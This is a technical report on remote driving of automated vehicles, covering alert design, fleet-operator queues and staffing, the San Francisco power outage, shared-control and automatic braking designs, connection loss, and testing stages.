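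A filter fails when someone behaves unusually, which is often when the driver most needs help. The person at the red signal may run for a bus, and roadworks may make the map wrong. Filtering by place is also risky because difficult places produce both useful and unnecessary alerts. Two-thirds of the trainees' poor responses to other road users happened at junctions, so a company that silenced alerts at busy junctions would miss much of the danger the alerts are meant to catch. Raising the threshold there is safer than switching the alert off, and the system should always alert the driver when a person is already in the car's path.

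Graded alerts still present weaker evidence, but less prominently. One type, the likelihood alert, shows the driver the software's estimate of how likely a danger is, for example by using one symbol for a possible danger and another for a probable one. With the Vay figures, a sound could mark cases above the high threshold and a silent outline those between the two thresholds. The driver would hear 114 true and 114 false alerts. Another 51 errors and about 2,200 false alarms would produce only an outline.

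This is probably the most useful remedy, because it reduces interruptions without discarding information. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, which concerns volcanoes, argues that people lose faith fastest in yes-or-no warnings that repeatedly prove false, and recommends presenting warnings as levels of risk. It is uncertain whether that advice applies to decisions made in two seconds. The driver may never see the outline for those 51 errors, or may learn to ignore outlines because only about 2% of them matter. The levels also have to be accurate. If "probable" dangers turn out to be real only one time in ten, drivers will discount that level too.

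Merging duplicates prevents one event from causing several alerts. A pedestrian walking along the kerb may cross the alert threshold repeatedly, and a camera and a radar may each report the same person. The software should group these reports and sound one alert. This reduces the number of alerts without changing what the system can detect, so it is easy to justify.

Software that merges repeat alerts may treat two dangers as one. A child may follow an adult off the kerb, or a second cyclist may be behind the first, and a rule that blocks all repeat sounds for ten seconds would silence the alert for the second person. It is better to merge alerts by person or vehicle than by time, and to let the alert sound again if the danger becomes more urgent. When it is unclear whether there are one or two people, the software should assume two.

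Suppressing an alert when the driver is already braking avoids telling the driver what they already know. Song and Wolfe cite a simulator study in which warnings that came after the driver had started to brake led to poor trust and compliance. The example alerts for remote driving avoid this by accounting for commands the driver has just sent.

However, a driver who is pressing the brake may not be braking hard enough. Nearly all of Vay's novices who braked late for a sign had seen it and still couldn't stop in time, so an alert that goes silent whenever the driver presses the brake could miss the error it was meant to prevent. The driver might also be braking for a car ahead without having noticed a pedestrian beside it. The example pedestrian alert allows for both cases because its sound ends only when the driver is braking hard enough to stop before reaching the pedestrian. If the driver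 releases the pedal early, the sound should return.

A company can find the alerts that need these changes through periodic review. Reviewers watch video of a sample of alerts and record whether each one pointed to a danger that needed a response, what triggered it and what the driver did. They should judge the situation at the time of the alert, since an alert can be correct even if the driver avoided a crash. In 40 hours of driving, the detector in the example would give about 144 false alarms but only 10 true ones. A company can therefore learn quickly what causes false alarms, but it needs months of data or many drivers to learn whether a change makes the detector miss more dangers.

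Reviewers will also disagree with each other. When Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 driving clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals for only 79% of the clips, even though they described fairly simple actions such as turning or changing lanes. Deciding whether a pedestrian was a danger is harder, so at least two people should judge the doubtful cases.

A review that covers only alerts will never find a hazard that triggered none. Drivers hear false alarms and complain about them, but they have no reason to complain about a missed hazard that ends safely. Over several reviews, this imbalance could push the threshold steadily upwards. Reviewers should also watch random stretches of driving without alerts, as well as every case of hard braking and every takeover by a safety driver, and count the dangers that triggered no alert.

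## Arranging alerts for an operator who watches several vehicles

The alerts described so far reach a remote driver who is already looking at the road. An operator who covers many automated vehicles may have nothing to do for a long time and then receive several requests within seconds, each from a car whose surroundings they have never seen. The operator can miss an alert, or notice it but be unable to respond until they finish with another car.

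### Missed alerts during monitoring

Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, copied a control station that the car-parts supplier Valeo uses for four vehicles. Sixteen people watched maps, vehicle data and camera pictures on separate screens for 15 minutes at a time. Every 20 to 30 seconds something changed, such as a battery symbol dropping to one bar or a camera picture freezing. Only half of the 36 changes mattered, and participants had seven seconds to call out the right word for each one that did.

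In a study by Kalamkar and colleagues, participants missed 25% of the relevant alerts when they only monitored, and 51.7% when they also drove a simulated car remotely. These averages include sessions with a virtual-reality headset, in which participants missed slightly more alerts. The researchers advise against giving one person both tasks, so if an operator starts driving one car, a colleague should take over the others.

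The alerts were silent and disappeared after five seconds, so adding a sound would probably have prevented many of the misses. In a second experiment, people reacted about 10% faster when all the information was on one large screen, but they did not miss significantly fewer alerts. Neither experiment reproduced the long quiet periods of real monitoring, because something changed about every 25 seconds. Even so, five people in the first experiment said they felt bored while monitoring.

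Vibration might help, but the evidence is weak. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone until up to three other vehicles converged on it. They rated their awareness higher with screens and a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were than with screens alone, and they reported no extra workload. But they also gave higher ratings with the vest on and the screens off, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge of the scene. The hazards came after about ten seconds, too soon to test whether vibration helps someone whose attention has drifted.

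### Several requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when up to four cars need help at once. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote control had 120 seconds to guide simulated cars through roadworks. They drew a path with the mouse, clicked points along it, or chose one of up to three paths that the car proposed.

| Requests at once | Workload (out of 20) | Total deviation from the lane centre |
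|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 168 |
| 2 | 7.77 | 355 |
| 3 | 8.85 | 566 |
| 4 | 9.54 | 686 |

The last column adds up the deviations of all the cars, so most of the increase reflects the number of cars. By a measure that averages over the cars, the deviation was 25% higher with four requests than with one. Missed requests and the time that stopped cars spent unattended also rose with the number of requests. The operators' guidance got somewhat worse, but the larger problem was that some cars waited too long for it.

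Choosing a proposed path was the easiest method, with an average workload of 6.06, compared with 7.95 for clicking points and 9.74 for drawing. But the experiment assumed that at least one proposed path was suitable, and a real car may not always propose one. Two requests at once scored worse for satisfaction than one, on a scale where lower scores are better. Colley and colleagues' conclusion that people were most satisfied with two requests is therefore not a good reason to give operators two at a time.

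### Waiting for a request or anticipating it

Most companies have the operator wait until a vehicle requests help. German law takes the same approach, according to *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024). The operator, whom the law calls a technical supervisor, steps in only when the vehicle reports something it can't handle, and the help must not be time-critical.

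Schrank and colleagues tested a workstation for this job with 34 people who had the legally required engineering qualifications. In one scenario, a car had stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings. Participants resolved the scenarios quickly even while doing a memory task, which stood in for the mental load of other vehicles. But the memory task didn't require them to understand a second traffic situation, so the result is only weak evidence that one operator can handle several cars.

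North Carolina State University's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* describes a more proactive arrangement proposed by Jing Feng, a psychologist there, and three colleagues. Operators would receive more information from the vehicles and monitor them more closely so that they could anticipate problems. Feng expects faster responses and fewer bad decisions, but the group has not tested the idea yet.

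The proposal's main drawback is how much of the operator's attention it requires. Feng says operators can monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. A company that adopted the proposal in full might therefore need one operator for every two or three cars. By contrast, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues report in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026) that in some commercial models one person supervises more than 30.

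The distance between an operator's vehicles also matters. Feng warns that one erratic driver could cause trouble for two vehicles at once if they are close together. But vehicles in the same area share the same roadworks and weather, so the operator has less to learn about each. Assigning vehicles that are far apart is probably safer if the operator may have to act quickly.

Closer monitoring could also tempt operators to intervene when the car doesn't need help. The display can reduce this risk, since Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions in an automated vehicle.

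### A queue with three operators

Suppose a company has 100 robotaxis on the road. Each sends one request per hour of driving and stops until an operator answers, which takes one minute on average. Three operators share the requests. These figures are invented, because all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say how often their assistants intervene.

The cars send just under 100 requests an hour, and the three operators together can answer 180. But requests arrive at random, so 28% of them come when all three are busy. The average wait, including requests that an operator answers at once, is 12 seconds.

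Now suppose every car sends requests ten times as often. At first, 1,000 requests arrive each hour, but the operators can answer only 180. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue grows only until 18 cars are still moving. Those 18 cars send 180 requests an hour, which is as many as the operators can answer. Of the other 82 cars, three are getting help and 79 are waiting. A new request waits 79 ÷ 180 hours, or about 26 minutes.

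| Operators | Average wait normally | Average wait in the surge | Cars stopped in the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 s | 43 min | 88 |
| 3 | 12 s | 26 min | 82 |
| 4 | 2 s | 18 min | 76 |
| 16 | 0 s | 8 s | 16 |

If a surge lasts ten minutes before the rate returns to normal, about 67 cars will have stopped, and the operators will need roughly another 35 minutes to clear the queue.

Adding one operator helps a lot on an ordinary day but very little during the surge. Sixteen operators could handle the surge, but 13 of them would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time. Reducing the number of requests is more practical. If better software limited the surge to twice the normal rate, about a dozen cars would be stopped instead of 82.

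Operators can only anticipate trouble for cars they have been following, so the proactive approach needs something like a separate group of cars for each operator. In the example, the three operators take requests from any car. Giving each a separate group of 33 cars would raise the average wait on an ordinary day from 12 seconds to about 60, because one operator could have a queue while another was idle.

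As a compromise, cars can send early notices, for example when roadworks ahead will probably require help. But if cars sent four early notices for every request and an operator looked at each for ten seconds, the notices would occupy about 1.1 operators full time. Together with the requests, they would keep the three operators busy more than 90% of the time. Early notices therefore make sense only when they are usually followed by a request, or when stopping would be dangerous.

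Research on drones uses a simpler measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026) describes fan-out as an estimate of how many vehicles one person can control, based on how long each vehicle is active and how long each interaction takes. If a car needs one minute of help for every 60 minutes of driving, fan-out is about 60 cars per operator. That is an upper limit, because an operator with 60 cars would have almost no free time and a long queue. People can also be overloaded before they reach such a limit. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

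### The San Francisco power cut

A real surge came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

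Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

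Waymo does not give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of assistants working. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of an assistant's time, they would have required about 117 hours of work. The 70 assistants Waymo reported having on duty two months later could have done that in under two hours. The backlog therefore probably arose because requests came close together, took much longer than usual, or needed assistants with a particular certification.

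Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is mostly fair, but the two are hard to separate. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. With a larger fleet, they became too numerous for the assistants to answer promptly. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

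In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation.

### Staffing and delays in 2026

The table combines figures from the companies' letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 with further answers that his office collected.

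| Company | Cars per assistant on duty | One-way delay | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines (medians) | Typically nine-hour shifts |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Not disclosed | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 7 h 45 min, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
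| Motional | Not disclosed | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | Not disclosed | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours at the desk, plus breaks |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed |

Waymo's ratio counts its whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging. Waymo also reports that its cars drive more than four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles per assistant per hour. If the cars average 15 mph, each assistant covers about 23 moving cars on average, though the number will be higher at busy times.

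The delays in the table cover only the wireless link. Waymo says the average time from a request to an answer, including the assistant's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds", but gives no figure for its busiest hours. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced planned legislation on operators' locations, link delays, qualifications and reporting. The announcement includes nothing about limits on cars per operator or on waiting time. Such limits could matter more, since even the ordinary 12-second wait in the example is 48 times as long as Waymo's slower link delay.

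### Deciding who gets help first

When requests have to wait, software should put them in order. Participants in Colley and colleagues' experiment spent only a few percent of their viewing time on the list of waiting requests. One participant asked for the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent case after a short warning. An automatic switch could interrupt an operator halfway through guiding another car, so it is better to present the next case when the operator finishes and interrupt only for a crash or immediate danger.

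A reasonable order would be:

1. A crash, a fire or an injured person.
2. A car stopped where others might hit it, such as a fast lane or a level crossing.
3. A car blocking an ambulance or a line of traffic.
4. All other requests, starting with the oldest.

Putting urgent requests at the front of the queue helps even in a severe surge. In the example, one of the three operators becomes free every 20 seconds on average, so urgent requests will wait about 20 seconds instead of 26 minutes if they are rare.

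The software also has to account for the fleet as a whole. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut, so certain cars might have had to be freed first. A car at the front of a blocked line should move up the operator's queue even if its own problem is minor.

Several cars may also need the same answer. If an operator confirms that the lights at a junction are out, the system could pass that information to every approaching car. This saves time, but one wrong answer would affect many cars, so a second operator should check it.

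### Showing the operator what has happened

An operator who opens a request needs to know why the car stopped, what it plans to do next and whether anyone is inside. A replay of the ten seconds before the stop would show movements that a live picture misses, such as a police officer waving the car back. Motional's cars already send context and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or change.

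The station must also show how old the information is, because after a wait of several minutes the obstacle may have gone or a pedestrian may have walked in front of the car. The live picture should therefore be the largest thing on the screen, with the replay beside it. A request should disappear from the queue if the car solves the problem itself, which Waymo says usually happens before an assistant answers. Otherwise, operators waste time opening solved requests and may develop alert fatigue.

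When one operator passes a car to another, the new operator should see the earlier questions and answers. This matters most at the end of a shift. Waymo's typical shifts overlap by an hour, which leaves time to finish open cases or explain them to a colleague.

### Shift length and breaks

Nobody has established how long someone can safely do this work, and Feng lists shift length among the questions still to study. The safe length probably depends on the job. An assistant who only answers requests can let their attention wander in a quiet hour, because a sound can alert them. Someone who has to notice trouble without a prompt needs shorter periods at the screen. May Mobility's break after every 75 minutes seems a sensible starting point for monitoring. Aurora's 12-hour shifts would be hard to justify for monitoring, but Interiano says Aurora's specialists only respond to requests and take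 breaks away from their desks.

Breaks can also lengthen the queue. If one of the three operators in the example takes a break without a replacement, the average wait rises from 12 to 88 seconds.

### What the car should do while it waits

A car should be able to wait safely for as long as necessary, since the length of the queue for an operator is unpredictable. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers. Motional's cars stay stopped, and the company may send someone to help in person.

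A stopped car can endanger or delay other people even if its passengers are safe. The car should look for a place out of traffic before it stops, and keep checking whether it can continue without help. If it has already stopped in a lane, it should move to the kerb after a set time if the way is clear. Passengers also need to know that the car is waiting for the operator to respond, so they don't get out into traffic.

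The company can limit the queue by taking cars off the road early. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. In the queue example, three operators can support only about 20 cars during the surge. The company has to park the other 80 in suitable places, or they will stop wherever they need help.

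## Deciding when the vehicle should brake or steer by itself

An automated vehicle waiting for an assistant still does its own emergency braking. In remote driving, the person at the desk normally brakes, but some dangers appear too late for them to respond, so the vehicle has to act without waiting for a command.

### A rule for warning or acting

The vehicle must act by itself if the time left before a collision is shorter than the operator's time budget. If there is more time, a warning may be enough, but the operator may still fail to respond. The vehicle must therefore also brake by itself when the time left falls to the time it needs to stop, unless it has already received a strong enough braking command.

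Hosseini (2018), in *Conception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems for Precise and Safe Control*, calculated the distance a remote operator needs to stop a car when the video is heavily buffered and the brakes act 1.75 s after an obstacle appears. At 50 km/h, the operator can't stop in time for anything that enters the road less than 36 m ahead, even when braking at 8 m/s².

For the car in the earlier examples, travelling at 35 mph, the operator's limit is a time to collision of about 3.3 s if they react in 1.5 s and the brakes respond in 0.15 s. The vehicle's own limit is about 1.5 s.

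If a pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is 1.5 s away, the operator can't respond in time and the vehicle must brake hard at once. At 2.5 s the operator would still be too late, but the vehicle can stop by braking at 3.3 m/s², about half as hard. At 4 s the station should warn the operator, and the vehicle should intervene only if the operator hasn't braked enough by the time the pedestrian is 1.5 s away.

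The vehicle's response should depend on potential harm as well as timing. In the earlier example of a slow drift, the wheel crosses the line in 1.7 s, but the operator needs about 2.2 s to correct it, so under the rule the vehicle should act. However, crossing a line beside an empty lane does little harm, while a wrong steering correction could do a lot. The vehicle can slow down instead of steering while the station warns the operator. Slowing down also slows the drift, because the sideways speed is the forward speed multiplied by the sine of the car's angle to the line. If another vehicle is coming in that lane, harder braking is justified.

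At 35 mph (56 km/h), a parked car 80 m ahead is 5.1 s away, so there is time to warn the operator, who probably plans to drive round it. Hosseini compares the distance needed to brake for an obstacle with the distance needed to move 2 m sideways past it. Above about 41 km/h, steering needs less distance, so an operator at 35 mph can still steer past the car after it is too late to stop. If the vehicle brakes at the last point where it can still stop in time, it may interrupt a sensible manoeuvre. It should first check whether the operator's latest steering command would take it clear of the parked car.

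### Limiting the speed

The mildest intervention is for the software to limit the vehicle's speed, since the operator still chooses the path. Schimpe developed a version at the Technical University of Munich that can also stop the car (*Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, 2023).

Twenty times a second, the vehicle's software calculates a set of paths that cover the steering movements the operator might make next. On each path, the car would brake to a standstill. The software finds the shortest distance the car could travel on any of them before hitting something. It then picks a speed as close as possible to the one the operator wants, provided that the car can stop within that distance and doesn't corner or brake too sharply.

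Ignoring the response time of the brakes, the highest safe speed is:

√(2 × braking rate × clear distance)

With 5 m clear and a braking rate of 3 m/s², the car can travel at up to 5.5 m/s, or about 20 km/h, and still stop in time. The disadvantage of this limit is that the car also slows down when the operator is passing an obstacle safely but closely, because the operator could still turn into it.

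### Pushing back through the steering wheel

A counter-force in the steering wheel discourages a dangerous turn but leaves the operator in control. Hosseini's system defines a safety zone around the car that extends 1 m to each side and covers the path for the next 0.5 s. When an obstacle enters the zone on one side, the wheel pushes the operator's hands the other way. The torque rises gradually to at most 1.5 newton metres, which is weak enough for the operator to overcome.

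The station calculates the force, so the operator feels it without a network delay. The software first predicts where the car and the other road users are now, to avoid reacting to old positions.

Hosseini tested this in a simulator with four trained operators and a round-trip delay of 500 ms. They drove a double lane change between cones at 15 km/h and, at 30 km/h, a narrow street where a parked car suddenly pulled out. Each operator drove each course five times with the force and five times without it, always with a predictive display. With the force, all four had fewer collisions on the cone course, and their total on the street fell to two.

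The least experienced operator had fewer collisions with the force, but she stayed no closer to the middle of the lane and didn't feel safer. Hosseini suggests that the operator was concentrating too hard on coping with the delay to make proper use of the help. This is only a guess because the study had just four people, but it is a reason to train drivers on the basic controls before adding forces.

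### Blending human and computed steering

Blending changes the direction of the car itself. The simplest method is a weighted average:

steering = (1 − w) × operator's angle + w × computed angle

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025), which concerns shared driving in general, reports that a blended system avoided an obstacle with less overshoot than a human alone. The car also travelled 4.5 m farther in six seconds because the manoeuvre disturbed its progress less.

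If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the computer steers right, averaging their commands may send the vehicle straight into it. Model predictive control avoids this by searching for a path that stays close to the operator's commands and clear of obstacles. The software forecasts the results of many possible command sequences over the next few seconds, chooses the best one, applies only its first command and repeats the calculation.

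Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti (2021), in *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, describe such a controller, which recalculates every 50 ms. It minimises this cost, added up over the forecast:

nearness to obstacles + A × (steering difference)² + B × (speed difference)² + penalty for exceeding soft limits

The differences are between the operator's commands and the planned ones. The controller has to respect these constraints:

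- The plan starts from the car's current state and follows a simplified model of how the car moves.
- The steering angle, steering rate, speed and acceleration stay within set limits.
- The steering stays within a set range of the operator's angle.
- The car does not enter the space an obstacle occupies.

The last two limits are soft, so the controller can exceed them, but with a very large penalty. If they were hard limits, it might find no solution in a difficult situation.

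The weights determine whether the car tends to stop or swerve. In their overtaking test, Saparia and colleagues set the steering weight A to 1,000 and the speed weight B to 1, with steering in radians and speed in metres per second. Planning a full stop from the test speed of 3 m/s then adds a penalty of 9 per step, as much as changing the front-wheel angle by 5.4 degrees. If the other terms are equal, the controller will stop the car rather than change the angle by more than that.

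That test was entirely simulated, with a program acting as the operator. The program tried to overtake a parked car while another car approached, but steered on a path that would hit the parked car. The controller braked for the approaching car, waited, and then corrected the steering to get past the parked one. An older controller that could only steer collided with the approaching car. In a separate test with a round-trip delay of 500 ms, the car passed closely spaced obstacles without a collision, though at 3 m/s it moves only 1.5 m in that time. Neither test shows how people would respond to the corrections, because a simulated operator can't be surprised or annoyed by them.

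### What happened when people drove

Schimpe tested shared control with 32 people who had never driven remotely. They drove a one-tenth-scale car with a single camera around a 30 m course lined with foam cubes, with a varying added delay of up to 180 ms. Each person drove for five minutes without help, five with the speed limit, and five with a predictive controller that could change both speed and steering, in an order that varied between people. Schimpe asked them to cover as much distance as possible and deducted 30 m each time they collided or left the track.

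| | No help | Speed only | Steering and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, all drivers | 43 | 6 | 20 |
| Average distance | 338 m | 293 m | 265 m |
| Workload (lower is better) | 54.9 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Rated control of the car (out of 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The speed limit made people cover less ground, but they also had about one-sixth as many collisions per metre driven as they did without help, so the shorter distance doesn't explain the drop. The differences in workload were not significant.

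The steering controller took the car off the track 0.78 times per drive on average, which rarely happened in the other two conditions. The software had no information about where the track ended, and it sometimes steered to the wrong side of a cube. The constraints Schimpe lists for this version also omit the cap on steering corrections that Saparia and colleagues had used. Drivers found the steering controller more frustrating, and 23 of the 32 preferred the speed limit.

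Schimpe reports average scores of 291 m and 244 m for the two kinds of help, but the published distances and penalties give at most 287 m and about 223 m. The collision counts are therefore a better basis for comparison than the scores.

A wider course might have suited the steering controller better. Schimpe cites an earlier experiment with 20 people in which steering correction alone cut collisions from 0.41 to 0.11 per run. Drivers also drive a small car among foam cubes more boldly than they would a real one among pedestrians. Even so, a company choosing its first intervention should start with automatic speed reduction, because slowing gradually by mistake mostly just delays the car, whereas a mistaken steering correction can send it somewhere nobody intended.

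### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking overrides the operator completely. Hosseini's version uses a pair of cameras on the car to forecast the paths of other road users. If the car can stop gently before the predicted collision point, it brakes only as hard as it needs to. Otherwise it brakes fully.

A similar simulator test, again with four trained operators and a 500 ms delay, used a 20 km city route on which cars, cyclists and pedestrians suddenly crossed the operator's path. Each operator drove the route twice with the brake assistant and twice without. They had 12 collisions without it and none with it. Ten of the 12 involved crossing traffic. According to Hosseini, the emergency brakes then on the market could not handle crossing traffic because they reacted only to objects already in the car's path. A company that relies on a car's built-in system should check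 how it responds to someone still on the kerb.

The operators' braking was also gentler on average with the assistant, because it started earlier. All four said the assistant made driving safer, but two thought it intervened more than necessary.

Hosseini limited unnecessary braking by forecasting other people's movements only as far ahead as the communication delay. A longer forecast would probably prevent more collisions, but the car would also brake more often for people the operator had already seen.

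False detections are another cause of needless braking. When Hosseini ran the camera software on 2 minutes 36 seconds of recorded street scenes, it found 80 of the 88 moving people and vehicles and reported seven that weren't there, a rate of about 160 false detections an hour. If only one in a hundred made the car brake, it would still brake needlessly more than once an hour. Detectors have improved since 2017, but a company should measure this rate on its own routes before giving the software control of the brakes.

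### Who should have the last word

Letting the vehicle brake or steer by itself is most justified when a person is directly in front of it and any command from the operator would arrive too late. But this assumes that the vehicle has detected the danger correctly. Schimpe points out that remote driving is often a backup for an automated system that has failed. If that system stopped because it mistook steam for a wall, an override that uses the same sensors may prevent the operator from driving on.

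A false stop is also dangerous because the driver behind can't see a reason for it and may hit the car. A rear sensor could help the software brake more gently when another vehicle is close behind and the evidence of danger is weak. The software should not soften the braking for a person who is clearly in the road.

Hosseini's design lets the operator cancel automatic braking with a button on the wheel or by pressing the brake pedal. The button is reasonable, but the pedal is a poor choice. An operator who sees a danger presses the brake by instinct, and that replaces the automatic braking with the operator's own, even if it is weaker. In one recorded run, an operator did this about 5 m after the car had started to brake. There was no collision, but an operator who pressed too lightly could cause one. The vehicle would be safer if it applied the stronger of the two braking commands. Schimpe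 also recommends an emergency stop button that always works, so the operator can stop the car if the automation fails.

Cancelling does little to prevent a false emergency stop. If the operator takes 1.5 s to react and the delay is 0.3 s, a car braking hard from 35 mph will have lost well over half its speed before the cancellation arrives. The operator may also cancel a necessary stop because a pedestrian hasn't appeared on the screen yet. To prevent this, each cancellation could include the capture time of the image the operator was looking at. The vehicle would ignore any cancellation based on an image captured before it detected the hazard.

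The operator needs more freedom once the car has stopped. In *How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Rosenzweig, 2021), the head of Ottopia, which sells remote-driving systems, describes a car that keeps its brakes on while a hazard remains close. This protects a pedestrian who has fallen in front of the car, but a false detection could leave the car stuck in traffic. After looking at a current image of the scene, the operator should be able to hold down a release button and move off at walking pace.

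The car shouldn't speed up again by itself after an intervention. Some of Schimpe's participants were alarmed when it did, especially in turns. An operator who has kept the accelerator pressed during the intervention may not realise that the car will accelerate as soon as the software releases the brakes. Requiring the operator to lift the pedal and press it again would prevent this.

### Showing who is in control

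If the car slows for no visible reason, the operator may blame the network or press the accelerator harder. The screen should therefore show that the car has intervened, why it did so and how to cancel the intervention. In Hosseini's design, the outline that marks the car's predicted position blinks and turns red. This gets attention but doesn't show which object the car is braking for. A message such as "Vehicle braking: cyclist left", with an outline around the cyclist, would be clearer.

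It also helps to show the operator in advance where the vehicle will intervene. Rosenzweig describes two boundaries on the road ahead, one where the operator should begin to brake and one where the vehicle will brake regardless. For the car at 35 mph, these boundaries are about 51 m and 23 m from the obstacle. The station has to correct both for the video delay. Rosenzweig gives no test results, but the display fits the warn-or-act rule well because the operator can see how much time remains before the vehicle takes over.

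For steering, Saparia and colleagues propose a green cone that covers all the paths available to the controller, with its currently planned path drawn inside. Schimpe's display for the speed limit used red to mark places where the car might hit something, while the display for the steering controller used red to mark where the software was going to override the operator. A station that offers both kinds of help should give red only one meaning. Drivers rated both displays as helpful, at 3.9 and 3.5 out of 5, and some also wanted to know whether the car was about to slow down or stop completely.

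### When the connection fails

If the connection fails, alerts can't reach the operator and the vehicle can't receive commands. Before acting by itself, the vehicle has to detect that the connection is lost. At 50 km/h, it travels about 4 m without control if it waits 0.3 s for the next command, but with a much shorter wait, an ordinary brief network delay could trigger a stop.

The vehicle then needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stopped state that is as safe as circumstances allow. A car that can't drive itself can't keep going. Braking hard in the lane shortens the distance it travels without anyone controlling it, but the vehicle behind may hit it, as often happened in the simulations by Brettin and colleagues. Their scenes came from a straight street with a 50 km/h limit, and the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay and braked at no more than 3.4 m/s².

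| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The ranges come from two models of how the following driver brakes. When both cars braked at 6.5 m/s² and the driver behind reacted in one second, about 10% of the scenes ended in a collision. The percentages cover only scenes in which another vehicle was already following, and many scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles. But they show that gentler braking makes a collision much less likely if the driver behind is reasonably alert.

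Gentle braking also has a drawback, because the car can drift farther sideways before it stops. From 50 km/h, the car needs 56 m to stop when braking at 1.7 m/s², compared with 28 m at 3.4 m/s². If nothing corrects the steering, a heading error of just one degree takes the car almost a metre sideways over 56 m, enough to put it in the next lane or against a parked car.

The free corridor is a strip of road that the operator keeps clear so that the car has a path to follow when it stops. Hosseini used it in test drives and concluded that it was unsuitable, because the operator must rely on delayed video to keep the strip clear and may focus on it and neglect other traffic. Brettin and colleagues add that a long corridor is hard to keep clear on a busy street, while a short one requires the car to brake almost fully.

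To steer to the kerb and choose a safe place to stop, the vehicle has to drive itself for several seconds without supervision. Existing driver assistance can't do this. Brettin and colleagues explain that automatic emergency braking only responds to an imminent collision and may not prevent it, while lane-keeping and cruise control need a person to supervise them. German rules require a system for this manoeuvre that is separate from emergency braking, but don't specify what it must be able to do. It still makes sense to leave emergency braking on during a gentle stop, in case someone steps in front of the car.

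A company without such a system can reduce the risk by having the vehicle lower its speed limit when the signal weakens. From 30 km/h, a gentle stop at 1.7 m/s² takes about 20 m, less than the stronger stop from 50 km/h. A car that can only stop in its lane also shouldn't use fast roads or places with known gaps in coverage.

Once the car has stopped, it should keep its hazard lights on and stay where it is, even if the connection returns. Commands sent before the break may still arrive, and the operator has missed what happened in the meantime. The car should discard those commands and wait until the operator has an up-to-date view of the scene and deliberately takes control again.

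## Testing whether the alerts reduce errors

An alert system can detect hazards correctly and still not make driving safer, because the driver may ignore the alerts, brake too hard or stop looking for hazards. To find out whether the alerts help, a company has to compare driving with and without them. It can do much of the preparation before anyone uses the alerts in traffic.

### From recordings to public roads

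| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Which past errors the software would have detected, and how early | How drivers would have responded |
| Silent running, which logs alerts on live drives without showing them | False alarms per hour and lead times on the real network | How drivers would respond |
| Simulator with added delay | Responses to staged dangers, including some that the alert misses | Behaviour when a mistake could hurt someone |
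| Closed track | Whether the driver, network and brakes together stop a real car in time | False alarms in ordinary traffic |
| Public roads with a safety driver | Errors per 100 km in normal work | Rare serious crashes, or driving without a safety driver |

Replay takes little enough effort to repeat after every software change. The company should test on drives it didn't use to tune the software, preferably with other drivers and junctions. Even a good archive gives only rough estimates. If the software detected 90% of the 41 lane departures in Vay's record, the true detection rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Because the takeover changed the car's path, the recording also can't show whether the trainee would have corrected the error in time.

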